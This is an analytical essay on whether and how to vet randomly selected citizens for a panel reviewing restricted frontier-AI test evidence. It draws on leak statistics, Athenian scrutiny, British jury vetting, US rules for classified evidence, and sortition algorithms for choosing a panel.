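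Having relatives abroad is also a poor way to pick out people who would betray secrets. Of the 67 recent offenders, 31 (46%) had relatives abroad. The nearest figure for the public is the 29% of residents who are immigrants or their US-born children. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would betray a panel's secrets, and that 46% of betrayers and 29% of everyone else had relatives abroad. A rule that excluded everybody with relatives abroad would remove about 630 harmless people for each betrayer it caught, and would miss more than half of the betrayers. This is why adjudicators, who are far more selective than that, need to look at the details of a case, which takes time that a panel may not have.

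### Are people drawn by lot easier to bribe?

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argues in *Lottocracy* (2024) that choosing members by lottery makes a public body harder to capture, for much the same reasons the Yale students give. A briber has to approach strangers at short notice, and any of them may call the police.

A large panel makes votes harder to buy but does little to protect secrets. Suppose a company needs to change ten votes on a panel of 100, and each member it approaches has a 20% chance of reporting the offer. The chance that at least one of the ten will report it is 89%, so the company would do better to give up. A spy who wants the test results needs only one member. If the first one says yes, the spy has run only a 20% risk of being reported.

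Critics of lotteries reply that inexperienced people are easier to pressure. A civil servant with a clearance has been briefed on how spies recruit people, has a security officer to call, and would lose a career and a pension if caught. A panelist serving for a few months has much less to lose, and may not realise that a generous new friend is trying to recruit them.

Juries offer some evidence, since jurors are also ordinary people with temporary power over something valuable. In 1987 a New York jury acquitted the mafia boss John Gotti after one juror, George Pape, sold his vote for $60,000. Pape hid his friendship with an associate of Gotti's during jury selection, and he offered his vote through that friend. A proper background check might have found the connection. In June 2024, during a large fraud trial in Minneapolis, a woman left a bag containing about $120,000 at a juror's home and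 promised more in return for an acquittal. The juror called the police as soon as she heard about it.

These cases can't establish how often jurors take bribes, because there may be others that never came to light. They do suggest that experience matters less than the critics think. Pape needed no persuading, and the young juror in Minneapolis recognised a crime without any training. But a plain bribe is the easiest approach to recognise. Kuo's friendship with Bergersen would have been much harder to report, because for a long time there were only dinners and trips to report.

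### How much vetting would reduce the risk

The chance of a leak depends on how many panelists would betray a secret, how well vetting identifies them and how large the panel is. For a citizen panel, only the size is known, so any estimate has to use hypothetical numbers for the other two.

Suppose one person in 1,000 would betray the panel's secrets if given the chance. Suppose also that vetting flags 70% of those people, a generous assumption, and 10% of everyone else, which is close to the CIA's reported refusal rate. Among 10,000 candidates, vetting would catch seven of the ten betrayers. It would also exclude 999 of the 9,990 harmless people, or about 143 for each betrayer caught.

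To fill a single 100-seat panel, officials would have to check about 111 people and turn away about 11. All 11 would usually be harmless, and only about one panel in thirteen would have a would-be betrayer screened out. Vetting would cut the chance of seating at least one betrayer from 9.5% to 3.3%.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumed rate of betrayal. The table keeps the same checks and varies the rate.

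| Share of people who would betray secrets | Harmless people excluded per betrayer caught | Chance of a betrayer, 100 seats, no vetting | 100 seats, vetted | 12 seats, no vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 63% | 29% | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 143 | 9.5% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 14,300 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The known cases support the lowest rate. One or two offenders a year among four million clearance holders comes to roughly one in 140,000 over a twenty-year career. But clearance holders have already passed vetting, some spies were never found, and most clearance holders never handle anything a foreign government would make a special effort to get. A panel with the only independent power to approve a frontier model would attract more attention than an average government office. The rate for its members could be well above one in 100,000, though there is no evidence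 that it would reach one in 100.

Vetting makes the most difference in the middle of that range. If betrayal is as rare as the known cases suggest, an unvetted panel would almost never contain a betrayer, and officials would exclude thousands of harmless people to prevent almost no leaks. If one person in 100 would betray the panel, the chance of a leak would still be 29% after vetting, too high for any sensible agency to show the panel dangerous material. At one in 1,000, vetting prevents about six leaks in every 100 panels. Whether that justifies excluding 11 people per panel depends on the harm a leak would do. It might if the evidence described an unpatched security flaw in hospital software, but probably not if it was a company's sales forecast.

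The checks might also catch fewer betrayers than the example assumes. If they caught 30% rather than 70%, they would exclude 333 harmless people for each betrayer caught, and the chance of a betrayer on a panel of 100 would fall only from 9.5% to 7.5%. No published study gives the true catch rate, because nobody follows up the people whom vetting rejects to see whether they would have spied.

Carelessness may be the most common problem, and vetting does least about it. Court cases provide some record of spying, but a panelist who lets a detail slip to a friend is unlikely to be prosecuted or even noticed, so there are no figures for carelessness. If each of 100 members had a 1% chance of a serious slip, the chance of at least one would be 63%. The guidelines on alcohol and on handling protected information might remove a few people likely to talk, but most indiscreet people have no record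 of it. Training and strict rules about papers and phones would prevent more slips than vetting.

Letting fewer people see the secret protects it better than vetting a large panel. At a betrayal rate of one in 1,000, an unvetted panel of 12 has a 1.2% chance of including a betrayer, compared with 3.3% for a vetted panel of 100. Vetting the 12 as well would lower their figure to 0.4%. Cutting the panel from 100 to 12 would also reduce the risk of a careless slip from 63% to 11%, which no background check could do.

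However, a panel of 12 is often too small to represent the public, which is much of the reason for using a lottery. If a minority makes up 15% of the public, a random draw of 12 people would include none of its members about one time in seven, while a draw of 100 would almost never leave them out. A small panel is also easier to bribe. A company could reverse a seven-to-five majority by changing two votes.

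## How have courts and oversight bodies vetted ordinary citizens?

In the fifth and fourth centuries BC, Athens filled most public offices by lottery and checked the winners before letting them serve. The check, called the dokimasia, covered more than a thousand men a year, from the 500 members of the council that prepared the assembly's business down to market inspectors. Elected officials such as generals also had to pass it.

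Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution* describes how Athens vetted its nine archons, who were among the city's senior officials. The council asked each man to name his parents and both grandfathers, and to say where his family's shrines and tomb were. It also asked whether he treated his parents well, paid his taxes and had done his military service, and he had to bring witnesses. The examiner then invited anyone who wished to accuse him, heard both sides and called a vote. A law court voted afterwards, and its decision was final. In earlier times, a man the council rejected could not appeal. All the members had to vote even if no accuser came forward, so a candidate who had got rid of his accusers could still fail.

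Several of these questions resemble those on the SF-86, the American clearance form, which also asks about relatives, money and past conduct. But an Athenian candidate heard the accusation and answered it in person, so no official could reject him because of a file he had never seen. The people who decided were citizens, most of them also chosen by lot.

Historians disagree about the purpose of the dokimasia, the Athenian examination of candidates for office. None of its questions tested whether a man could do the job. Mogens Herman Hansen, a historian of Athenian democracy, concluded that it covered a candidate's legal standing, conduct and political loyalties, and that it was usually a formality. Others see it mainly as a political filter, because the surviving speeches dwell on what candidates did under the Thirty, a violent oligarchy that ruled Athens in 404–403 BC. An amnesty protected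 most of the oligarchy's supporters from prosecution, but an accuser could still raise their past at a dokimasia. However, a candidate whom nobody accused did not need a speechwriter, so the speeches probably exaggerate how often politics came up.

In Athens in 382 BC, the lottery picked Leodamas as archon, but the court rejected him. His substitute was Evandros, who had served in the cavalry and on the council under the oligarchy of the Thirty. In *On the Scrutiny of Evandros*, the speech Lysias wrote for Evandros's accuser, the accuser thought him unfit for any office but conceded that a bad council member could do little harm, because he was one of 500, served for a single year, and could easily be stopped by the others. An archon, by contrast, held his office alone and then joined the Areopagus, the court that tried murder, for life. Evandros passed the scrutiny and served his year.

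The accuser's point about the council is a good argument against strict vetting of a large panel if the only danger is a bad vote. It does not work for secrets, because 499 honest members cannot stop one dishonest member from leaking them. At the last section's rate of one betrayer per 1,000 people, a body of 500 would have a 39% chance of including at least one, compared with 9.5% for a panel of 100.

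### Jury vetting in Britain

British courts have faced the problem of secrets more directly because they sometimes hear evidence in private. In 1978 Attorney General Sam Silkin, the government's chief legal adviser, told MPs that officials had been checking jurors since at least 1948, but that no one had brought the practice under control until 1974–75 (Hansard, 1978).

Silkin drew up guidelines with the home secretary and the Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP) after an IRA bombing campaign in 1974. The DPP sent them to his staff in June 1975 and the home secretary sent them to police chiefs that October, but the public did not see them until October 1978. Silkin denied hiding anything, pointing out that he had answered an MP's question in 1975 and that the home secretary had followed up with a letter. Alexander Lyon, an MP who was at the Home Office at the time, said he was surprised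 to read the guidelines in *The Times*.

Jury vetting in Britain became public because of the ABC trial, named after its three defendants. In February 1977 the journalists Crispin Aubrey and Duncan Campbell visited John Berry, a former soldier who had worked in signals intelligence, at his London flat. Police arrested all three as they left. According to *ABC Case*, a page on Campbell's website, Berry's information was largely out of date. Prosecutors still charged them under section 1 of the Official Secrets Act, which, according to the University of Warwick's *The ABC Trial*, had never before been used against people who were not spies. During the first trial the defence discovered that the jury foreman was a former officer in the SAS, an army special forces unit, and that two other jurors had signed the Official Secrets Act, according to Past Tense's *This week in London secret history,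 1977* (2018). It then came out that the prosecution had vetted the jury list.

The judge abandoned that trial. Early in the second, a new judge told reporters not to mention the vetting. Silkin broke that order when he published the guidelines a few weeks later, and the judge regarded this as contempt of court, according to State Research, a group that monitored the police and security services. The judge threw out the section 1 charges, and none of the three defendants went to prison.

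Vetting did not put the former SAS officer on the jury. He could have been selected by chance, since a great many soldiers and civil servants had signed the Act. But officials were looking for people who might be disloyal to the state, and had little reason to worry about someone unusually close to it. The guidelines did require prosecutors to tell the defence if they learned that a juror might be biased against the defendant. An agency vetting an AI panel could likewise overlook people who are too close to the agency. A retired employee with a clean record and many old friends there would pass more easily than almost anyone.

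When Silkin published the guidelines, he disclosed that prosecutors had vetted juries in 25 cases since 1975. In 14 of them, 12 about the IRA and two about official secrets, police had searched the files of Special Branch, the police unit that dealt with terrorism and subversion. In the other 11, which involved murder, armed robbery and international fraud, they had searched only criminal records. By October 1979 the total was 29, according to Hansard (1979).

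### What the files contained

In 1979 prosecutors vetted 93 potential jurors for the "Persons Unknown" trial, in which six people with anarchist connections were charged with conspiracy to rob and possessing weapons. The defence asked to do the same. Judge Brian Gibbens replied that he had no power to allow or forbid it, because both sides could make any lawful enquiries. He let the defence spend a limited amount of public money on private detectives.

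In *Juries* (Berlins, 1979), the legal journalist Marcel Berlins imagined detectives questioning a juror's neighbours, shopkeepers and colleagues, and predicted that people would try harder to avoid serving. A detective's visit could damage a person's reputation even if it turned up nothing. American clearance investigators ask neighbours and employers much the same questions, so his objection also applies to a vetted panel.

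The prosecution agreed to share what it had found, apart from "sensitive matters", and *The Guardian* published the details in September 1979. Police had something on file about 19 of the 93. Eight had convictions, at least four of which were old enough that the law treated them as spent. The other 11 had no convictions, and some were on file only because they had asked the police for help. Five of the 11 had been victims of crime, four were listed as associates of criminals, one had complained about the police, and one lived at an address that officers believed was a squat.

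The trial judge, Alan King-Hamilton, called the publication an outrageous intrusion. He discharged all 93 potential jurors and ordered prosecutors to vet a new group. The jury drawn from that group acquitted the four defendants who contested the charges.

The best-known case of harm to a juror came from the same trial. Prosecutors removed an eminent chartered accountant without giving a reason. Television and newspaper reporters pursued him, and he faced a good deal of uninformed criticism. In August 1980 the new Attorney General, Sir Michael Havers, explained the removal to MPs (Hansard, 1980). Police had found a document on a defendant that contained the accountant's name, address and telephone number, along with Lord Mountbatten's name, and it might have been a list of targets. A police officer had recognised the accountant's name. Prosecutors could not explain this during the trial without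 risking prejudice to the jury, so for months the public did not know that he had done nothing wrong.

Similar reasons for silence could arise on a panel that saw restricted evidence. An agency might know that a foreign intelligence service had been asking about a member but be unable to say so without revealing its source. If the panel's names were public, people who knew the member would see her leave under suspicion.

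### The courts and the 1980 limits

English judges disagreed about whether jury vetting was lawful. In March 1980 Lord Denning, one of the country's most senior judges, called police vetting of jurors unconstitutional, but his remark did not bind other courts. A few months later, in *R v Mason*, the Court of Appeal approved the practice. Police may search criminal records to find people whom Parliament has disqualified from juries. Prosecutors may also use other information from the search, such as a minor conviction that does not disqualify anyone, to exclude a juror. David Mellor, an MP, objected that this flouted the will of Parliament, which had decided which convictions should keep people off juries.

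Havers announced tighter guidelines on 1 August 1980. Police could now search Special Branch records only with his personal authority, and only in terrorism cases, or in national security cases where the court expected to hear evidence in camera. Vetting had previously also covered organised crime and non-terrorist cases with strong political motives. The change seems to have sharply reduced vetting. Prosecutors had vetted 11 juries in 1977 and 1978 (Hansard, 1979). In the first 11 months of the new limits, Havers received two requests for a check and granted both (Hansard, 1981).

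In February 1986 Havers admitted that MI5, as well as the police, had been checking jurors in national-security cases. The 1978 and 1980 guidelines had both left this out, and ministers had since given MPs misleading answers. Havers apologised and said the omission was inadvertent (Hansard, 1986). Even if it was, officials had told the public about the checks only after a trial exposed them, and had then described them incompletely for more than seven years.

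In the same answer, Havers explained the reason for vetting jurors who hear secrets. He feared that a juror, "either voluntarily or under pressure, may make an improper use of evidence" given in closed court. He treated this as separate from the risk that extreme political beliefs would affect a verdict.

MPs who opposed the checks mostly responded to the concern about biased jurors. English juries can convict or acquit by ten votes to two, so, as Berlins pointed out, it takes three jurors to prevent a just verdict. The opposition spokesman Jeffrey Thomas made the same argument to Havers in 1980, and Lysias wrote something similar about the council of 500. The argument does not address the risk of a juror who discloses secrets. Christopher Price, another MP, argued that each revision of the guidelines risked eroding the tradition of the random jury. Havers replied that any right to object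 to jurors limits random selection to some extent. That is true, but an objection in court differs from a search of police files without the juror's knowledge.

Thomas also feared that people would avoid jury service if they thought the state was looking into their private lives. The effect is probably small on a British jury, because service is compulsory and the state searches files it already has. It would matter more for a panel of volunteers who had to fill in a long questionnaire.

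### How a check works now

The Crown gained an advantage in 1988, when Parliament abolished the defence's right to reject jurors without giving a reason. The limit on such challenges had already fallen from seven to three in 1977. Prosecutors kept their own version, the right to make a juror "stand by for the Crown". The court then returns to that juror only if it runs out of other people.

In *R v McCann*, an IRA case, the Court of Appeal held that checks under the guidelines and the Attorney General's use of the right of stand by were constitutional. Statewatch's *MI5 court appearance* reports that, around the same period, Sir Nicholas Lyell, then Attorney General, confirmed he had authorised a check in a trial connected with Meibion Glyndŵr, a Welsh group that set fire to English-owned holiday homes.

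The current rules date from November 2012. According to Hansard's *Jury Checks and Crown's Right of Stand By* (2012), the Attorney General revised them to reflect changes in the law on disclosing evidence and in how the police and security services are organised. The Attorney General's *Jury vetting* (2012) sets out the procedure, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *Jury Vetting* adds detail for prosecutors.

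Courts automatically check every juror for disqualifying convictions. A wider "authorised check" begins when a police chief or prosecutor thinks a case needs one and refers it to the Director of Public Prosecutions (DPP). If the DPP considers a check necessary and proportionate, the DPP applies to the Attorney General, who must decide personally. The DPP then tells the senior judge for the area that a check is taking place. Police search their own records and sometimes ask MI5 to search its files. They may not make general enquiries about a juror, except to confirm the juror's identity.

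The results go back to the DPP, who decides what the prosecution's barrister needs to know. The Attorney General must personally give approval again before anyone is excluded, and the information must give strong reason to believe that the juror is a security risk, is open to improper approaches or would be swayed in reaching a verdict. Before the juror takes the oath, the barrister asks them in open court to stand by, and need not say why. Whether the defence learns what the check found depends on the normal disclosure rules. The DPP records whom each side removed and sends the Attorney General a copy.

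Either side can instead challenge a juror for cause. It has to produce some evidence that the juror is biased, and the judge decides. This is fairer to the juror but unlikely to suit a prosecutor whose evidence comes from MI5.

The British procedure's strengths are that it covers few cases, relies on existing records, and requires a named person to approve each exclusion. Panelists checked this way would have no form to fill in and no interview to attend, so the check would drive away few volunteers. The main weakness is that the person who gives approval is a minister in the government that is bringing the case. Prosecutors are advised to send the request for a check with the papers asking for consent to prosecute, so the same office may consider both together. In the hospital software example, the equivalent would be letting the department that wanted the model released decide who was fit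 to judge it.

### Whom the British checks removed

The government has published very little about whom the checks excluded. The only count seems to be in a February written answer in Hansard (1985). Havers said he had received five reports from the DPP, covering ten jurors, since August 1980. The Crown had challenged three of those jurors, and the defence had challenged one after prosecutors passed on what they knew.

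Nobody published the size of the five jury panels. If each had 93 people, like the panel in the "Persons Unknown" case, the Crown removed about 0.6% of the people on them. The rate would be higher if the panels were smaller. US Navy adjudicators refused a similar share, 0.5%, but the two groups are very different. At a rate of 0.6%, a panel of 100 would lose at least one person in fewer than half of all draws.

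The answer gives no age, race, occupation or reason for any of the four. Havers said that prosecutors could not challenge people merely for belonging to a particular party, to the National Council for Civil Liberties or to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. But his predecessor had refused to define "extreme political beliefs" in terms of particular organisations. Outsiders cannot check how officials applied the phrase, and according to Statewatch, defence lawyers never learn who has been removed.

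Havers described two other jurors in 1980. One was the accountant, and the other, who was on the jury list for a terrorist trial, was the mistress of Michael X, a Black Power activist whom Trinidad had hanged for murder the week before. Both attracted attention because of their connection to somebody else, as a panelist with a sister in Shanghai would. These two examples are weak evidence about the other cases, since a minister defending his policy picks examples that make it look sensible.

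Even less is known about the routine check for convictions, which affects far more people. When asked how many jurors had failed it and why, a Home Office minister said the department kept no central records (Hansard, *Jurors vetting*).

New Zealand has tried to prevent a similar kind of secrecy inside the prosecution. In *SGPG Jury selection*, Crown Law, the government's legal office, tells prosecutors not to use "blind vetting", in which police cross names off a jury list without saying why. A prosecutor who doesn't know the reason can't judge whether the defence is entitled to hear it. An organiser who received a list of cleared panelists from a security agency would be in the same position.

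Apart from the exclusions, the main worry about vetting is that it produces a compliant jury. The most famous vetted jury defied the judge. In 1985 Clive Ponting, a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, stood trial for leaking documents about the sinking of the Argentine warship *General Belgrano*. The judge told jurors that the public interest was whatever the government of the day said it was, which all but directed them to convict, but they acquitted him. Scottish Legal News' *Clive Ponting's timely legal legacy* reports that the judge had to be talked out of dismissing the jury halfway through. This case and the "Persons Unknown" acquittals show that vetting does not reliably remove independent-minded people. But both cases became famous partly because of their verdicts, and less famous vetted juries may have been more compliant.

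### The American rule for jurors

American federal courts do not require security clearances for jurors. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 directed the Chief Justice to write rules for protecting secrets in criminal trials. Warren Burger issued them in 1981 and John Roberts revised them in 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)*, the rules do not require jurors to be investigated or cleared, and they do not interfere with a jury's work. Jurors may see classified documents that become evidence, but the judge should consider warning them not to reveal what they learn.

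Almost everyone in the courtroom other than the jurors needs approval. Reagan (2013) explains in *Keeping Government Secrets*, a guide for judges, that life-tenured federal judges are exempt, but magistrate judges and law clerks must get clearances. So must court reporters, even though they hear the same testimony as the jurors. An appeals court ruled in 1990 that the executive branch could investigate court staff without violating the separation of powers. Letting it investigate jurors would be harder to justify, since the executive branch also brings the prosecution and would be choosing who judged its own case.

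American jurors face other filters. They must be citizens, and a felony conviction disqualifies them unless they have regained their civil rights. Lawyers also question them before the trial, sometimes at great length. Berlins describes how in 1970 it took four months and more than 1,000 rejections to seat 12 jurors for the trial of the Black Panther leader Bobby Seale. For the juror, this is much closer to the Athenian method than the British one, because the lawyers question her in person and she can answer.

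American jurors can see classified evidence without being vetted, and there seems to be no public case of one leaking it. But jurors often see much less than the full file, because the judge and lawyers decide before the trial which secrets the jury needs, and the government may offer a summary in place of a document. In 1977 an appeals court held that a contract dispute between two defence companies, Loral and McDonnell Douglas, was unsuitable for a jury because whoever decided the facts would have had to read a large amount of classified material. The American rule therefore works partly because courts limit the secrets jurors see. It may not carry over to a citizen panel that had to read complete test reports, which would look more like the Loral case than an ordinary espionage trial.

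### Standing bodies with lay members

Bodies that oversee police and intelligence services are closer to the proposed AI panels in that their members serve for years. But those members are not drawn by lot, so somebody has usually considered whether a candidate would pass vetting before proposing them.

Norway's parliament elects the seven members of the EOS Committee, which oversees the country's intelligence and security services. Members don't have to be experts, but they cannot be sitting members of parliament or have worked for the services. All need clearance at the highest national level and under Norway's treaties with its allies. The National Security Authority carries out the background checks, but parliament's presidium (its presiding officers) decides whether to clear a member. The services can therefore supply information about the people who will inspect them, but they cannot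 veto anyone.

The committee also handles complaints from ordinary Norwegians who have been refused a clearance. In 2019 it reported that the authorities were deciding similar cases differently when candidates had ties to other countries. People with such ties are also the group most at risk under the American foreign influence guideline. Norway learned of the problem because the committee, as an outside body, could read the files. There seems to be no published count of people who failed the committee's own vetting. Parliament's parties would have good reason not to nominate anyone doubtful, so a low count would be weak evidence of how people chosen by lottery would fare.

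In Oakland, California, the city charter requires background checks for members of the civilian Police Commission, which oversees the police department, and bars the department from carrying them out. Former Oakland officers cannot serve, and the charter asks for members from the communities that have the most contact with the police. Those communities are likely to include more people with arrest records, so a strict check would make it harder to represent them. Some other American cities exclude anyone with a felony conviction.

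English police forces invite local people onto scrutiny panels that review stops, searches and the use of force. Members may watch body-worn camera footage, which can show victims, children and the insides of homes. Forces set their own rules, and some vet members before they can watch. Yet the people who know most about being stopped and searched may be the least likely to pass police vetting, or to agree to it. Northamptonshire Police avoids this problem in its "reasonable grounds" panels, which read anonymised records of stops and judge whether the officer had a good enough reason. Members of the public can take part without a security check because the records don't identify anybody.

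None of these bodies appears to publish who applied, who failed the check and who dropped out on hearing about it, so they are useful mainly as examples of who should run the vetting. Norway and Oakland both keep the final decision away from the organisation under scrutiny, while Britain leaves its jury checks to a minister. Oakland's rule would be the easiest to copy for an AI panel that saw only company secrets, since any competent investigator could do the work. If the panel saw classified material, investigators would need government files, and Norway's separation of checking from deciding would fit better.

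### From one trial to a standing panel

A jury hears one case, but a panel that served for two years would see tests of several models, and the methods behind those tests would still be sensitive when the next model arrived. A single leak could therefore do more damage, and a spy would have longer to find and get to know a member. Both are reasons to vet a standing panel more carefully than a jury. There would also be more time to do so. British jury checks have to be quick enough not to delay a trial, which is one reason they rely on existing files, whereas panel members could go through a slower and fairer process before they saw anything secret.

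Federal grand jurors don't need security clearances, even though they can serve for 18 months, or 24 with an extension, and hear evidence in secret. A grand jury consists of 16 to 23 citizens drawn from the general public, who decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence to charge someone. A court can punish jurors for contempt if they reveal what happened. But prosecutors choose most of what a grand jury sees. If an agency chose an AI oversight panel's evidence in the same way, the panel would need less vetting but would also be less able to notice what the agency had left out.

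Trials also differ from panels in what happens when the government withholds classified information. An American defendant has a right to a jury and to the evidence needed for a defence. If the government refuses to release classified information that the judge considers necessary, and no summary is an adequate substitute, the judge can dismiss the charges. Prosecutors therefore risk losing cases through excessive secrecy, which gives them a reason to find a version that uncleared citizens can see. None of the proposals for AI panels described earlier appears to include an equivalent rule. If an agency decided that the results of the hospital software test were too sensitive for the 100 citizens, it could withhold them and the company could release its model anyway.

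## Can the lottery be designed to correct for vetting?

If an agency insists on vetting panel members before showing them restricted evidence, organisers can still use the lottery to compensate for the effect on the panel's make-up. They can invite more people from groups that fail more often, set quotas for those groups and keep replacements ready. Software already helps organisers do this for ordinary assemblies, which lose members to illness, work and childcare problems. Nobody appears to have used it with background checks, so any figures for a vetted panel have to come from worked examples.

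### How the software chooses a panel

Number the volunteers in the pool from 1 to n, and let k be the number of seats. For each group g that organisers care about, such as women or people under 30, let ℓ(g) and u(g) be the quota's minimum and maximum. A valid panel is any set of k volunteers that meets every quota:

ℓ(g) ≤ number of panel members who belong to g ≤ u(g), for every group g

Everyone has an age, a sex and a region, so the groups overlap and organisers can't simply hold a separate lottery in each one. Flanigan and Volić (2026) explain in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* that even working out whether a valid panel exists is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

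The lottery gives each valid panel a probability of being chosen. A volunteer's chance of a seat is the total probability of all the panels that include them. The chances of everyone in the pool always add up to k, the number of seats, so software can only change how evenly those chances are shared.

A small example shows how much room there is to do this. Eight people volunteer for two seats, and the quotas require one man and one woman, one under 50 and the other over 50. The volunteers are one younger woman, one older man, three older women and three younger men. The younger woman can serve only with the older man, while each older woman can serve with any of the three younger men, so there are ten valid panels. If the organisers pick one of the ten at random, the younger woman and the older man each have a 10% chance of a seat and the other six people each have 30%. If they instead give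 the panel with the younger woman and the older man a 25% chance and split the remaining 75% equally among the other nine panels, all eight people have a 25% chance of a seat.

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents Leximin, a method for finding such lotteries. It makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Since a real pool may have far too many valid panels to list, Leximin starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery over those. It then searches for the panel that would improve the lottery most, adds it and repeats until no panel would help. A theorem in geometry guarantees that a fairly small number of panels is enough.

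Before this, the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, used software that filled seats one at a time and avoided choices that looked likely to break a quota later. It usually found a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of selection. Flanigan and colleagues compared it with Leximin on data from ten real assemblies. In one, 825 people had volunteered for 75 seats, so the average chance of selection was 9.1%. The older software gave the least favoured volunteer at most a 0.03% chance, while Leximin gave everyone at least 2.4%. The volunteers with very low chances under the older software mostly had several traits that were too common in the pool. In nine of the ten assemblies, it left at least one volunteer with almost no chance.

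### What has come after Leximin

Organisers still use Leximin widely, but researchers have found two weaknesses. It raises the lowest chances of selection but does little to limit the highest, so a volunteer with a rare combination of traits can be almost certain of a seat, which gives people a reason to lie. Theoretical work from 2024 showed that as a pool grows, people who misreport their traits can raise their own chance under Leximin by almost 100 percentage points. An agent who volunteers for a panel on frontier AI would have a good reason to do this. Carmel Baharav and Bailey Flanigan designed a method called Goldilocks, also in 2024, to avoid both very low and very high chances.

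Leximin's other weakness is that it may use only a few of the possible panels. In the example with eight volunteers, it could give everyone a 25% chance using just four panels. Each older woman would then always serve with the same younger man, and most of the possible combinations could never occur.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, April 2026) proposes instead to make the choice of panel as random as the quotas allow. In its simplest form, this means giving every panel that meets the quotas an equal chance of being chosen. An organiser could in principle do this by drawing panels at random from the pool until one met the quotas, but that could take practically for ever. The new method counts the valid panels and uses the counts to draw one directly. It did this within 20 minutes for 78 of 86 real recruitment problems. The other eight all had at least eight kinds of quota,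 such as age, region and education.

De Azevedo and Gölz also compared the fairness of the methods on the 47 cases that all of them could solve.

| Average over 47 real cases | Older software | Leximin | Goldilocks | Maximum randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest chance of any volunteer | 2.1% | 8.0% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Largest chance of any volunteer | 87.6% | 97.5% | 95.8% | 90.9% |
| Inequality of chances (Gini coefficient, 0 = equal) | 0.505 | 0.441 | 0.443 | 0.478 |

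Maximum randomness is less fair to individuals than Leximin. In the small example, it gave the younger woman a 10% chance instead of 25%. In a second version of the method, organisers set everyone's chances in advance, for example by copying Leximin's, and the software then finds the most random lottery that produces them. In the same example, it would give one panel a probability of one quarter and each of the other nine one twelfth. This version is much slower and solved only 48 of the 86 cases using Leximin's chances.

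One experiment in the same paper tested how well panels represent traits that have no quotas. This matters for vetting because organisers rarely set quotas for debts, relatives abroad or old convictions. The researchers dropped the quotas for one trait at a time, such as age, and checked how often the resulting panels would have met them by chance. Leximin and Goldilocks did worse than the more random methods, and in many cases none of the panels they might draw met the missing quotas. The results improved when the researchers kept each person's chance of selection under Leximin but spread the lottery over more panels. This suggests that a vetted panel should use this version where it runs fast enough, because it would represent the unmeasured traits in the cleared pool about as well as organisers can without measuring them.

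However, no lottery can select people who have already left the pool. In the earlier example, groups A and B make up 15% and 85% of the public and have pass rates of 50% and 90%. In a pool of 1,000, vetting would remove 75 people from group A and 85 from group B. If quotas reserve 15 of 100 seats for group A, each of its 75 remaining members has a 20% chance of selection, and each of group B's 765 remaining members has about an 11% chance. If the organisers ran the selection software after vetting, it would report a smallest chance of 11%, although the 160 people removed by vetting had no chance.

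Vetting can also lower the chances of people who pass it. If the older man in the small example failed, the younger woman would have nobody to serve with, so her chance of selection would fall to zero. Real panels are larger and their quotas looser, but someone with a scarce combination of traits could still lose much of their chance because other people failed.

### How many people to vet

Organisers who know the pass rates can work out how many candidates they need. Dividing seats by the pass rate gives the number that fills the seats on average. For group A's 15 seats that is 30 candidates, but 30 candidates would produce at least 15 passes only 57% of the time. To be 95% sure of filling s seats at a pass rate of p, organisers need the smallest m for which

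probability that at least s of m candidates pass = Σ (from j = s to m) C(m, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(m − j) ≥ 0.95

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from m. For group A the answer is 40 candidates, and for group B's 85 seats it is 100. The chance that both groups fill their seats is then about 92%. Vetting three more people, 42 from group A and 101 from group B, raises it above 95%.

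If 83% of group A and 93% of group B passed vetting, which is closer to what agencies report, 118 candidates (22 from group A and 96 from group B) would be enough to fill 100 seats. The pass rates also have to account for people who refuse vetting or drop out partway.

A wrong guess about the pass rate can leave seats empty. If organisers assume that half of group A will pass and the true rate is 40%, their 40 candidates will fill the 15 seats only about 68% of the time, and they would have needed 51. Vetting a small batch early would give only a rough estimate of the rate. If 10 of the first 20 people passed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

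The formula also assumes that one candidate's result has no bearing on another's. This is unlikely when a single decision affects a whole group. Suppose relations with one country could worsen during vetting, leading adjudicators to treat relatives there as a serious risk. Group A's pass rate might be 30% if this happens and 70% if it doesn't, with each equally likely. The average is still 50%, but drawing 40 candidates would now fill the seats only about 60% of the time. Organisers would need about 64 candidates to get back to 95%.

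Adding candidates from the same group is an inefficient way to protect against a shared shock. A reserve that included group A members with ties to several countries would work better, since one diplomatic quarrel would not affect them all.

### Vetting before or after the draw

Organisers can vet the whole pool before drawing the panel, draw the panel first and vet only its members, or vet a reserve somewhat larger than the panel and draw from those who pass. The table compares these options for groups A and B, with a pool of 1,000 and 100 seats.

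| | Vet the whole pool, then draw | Draw, then vet and replace | Vet a reserve, then draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 1,000 | about 124 | about 140 |
| Rounds of vetting | 1 | about 5 | 1 |
| Share of vetted but unseated people who failed | 18% | 100% | 75% |

Vetting only the people drawn requires the fewest checks, but the delay makes it hard to use. About 16 of the first 100 people would fail, and some of their replacements would fail too. With group A's pass rate at 50%, filling every seat would take about five rounds on average. If each round took 206 days, the average for a Top Secret clearance in early 2025, the panel would be ready in about three years. Even in the milder case, with pass rates of 83% and 93%, it would take about a year and a half. Vetting a reserve as well would take about 16 more checks but only one round.

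This order is also the worst for anyone who fails. If organisers hold the draw in public, everyone can compare the 100 names drawn with the 100 people who take their seats. Some of the missing people will have left for ordinary reasons, which gives the others a little cover, but if 5% would have dropped out anyway, about four in five of the missing would still have failed vetting. The chartered accountant in the "Persons Unknown" trial spent months under suspicion after a single unexplained removal, whereas this panel would have about 16.

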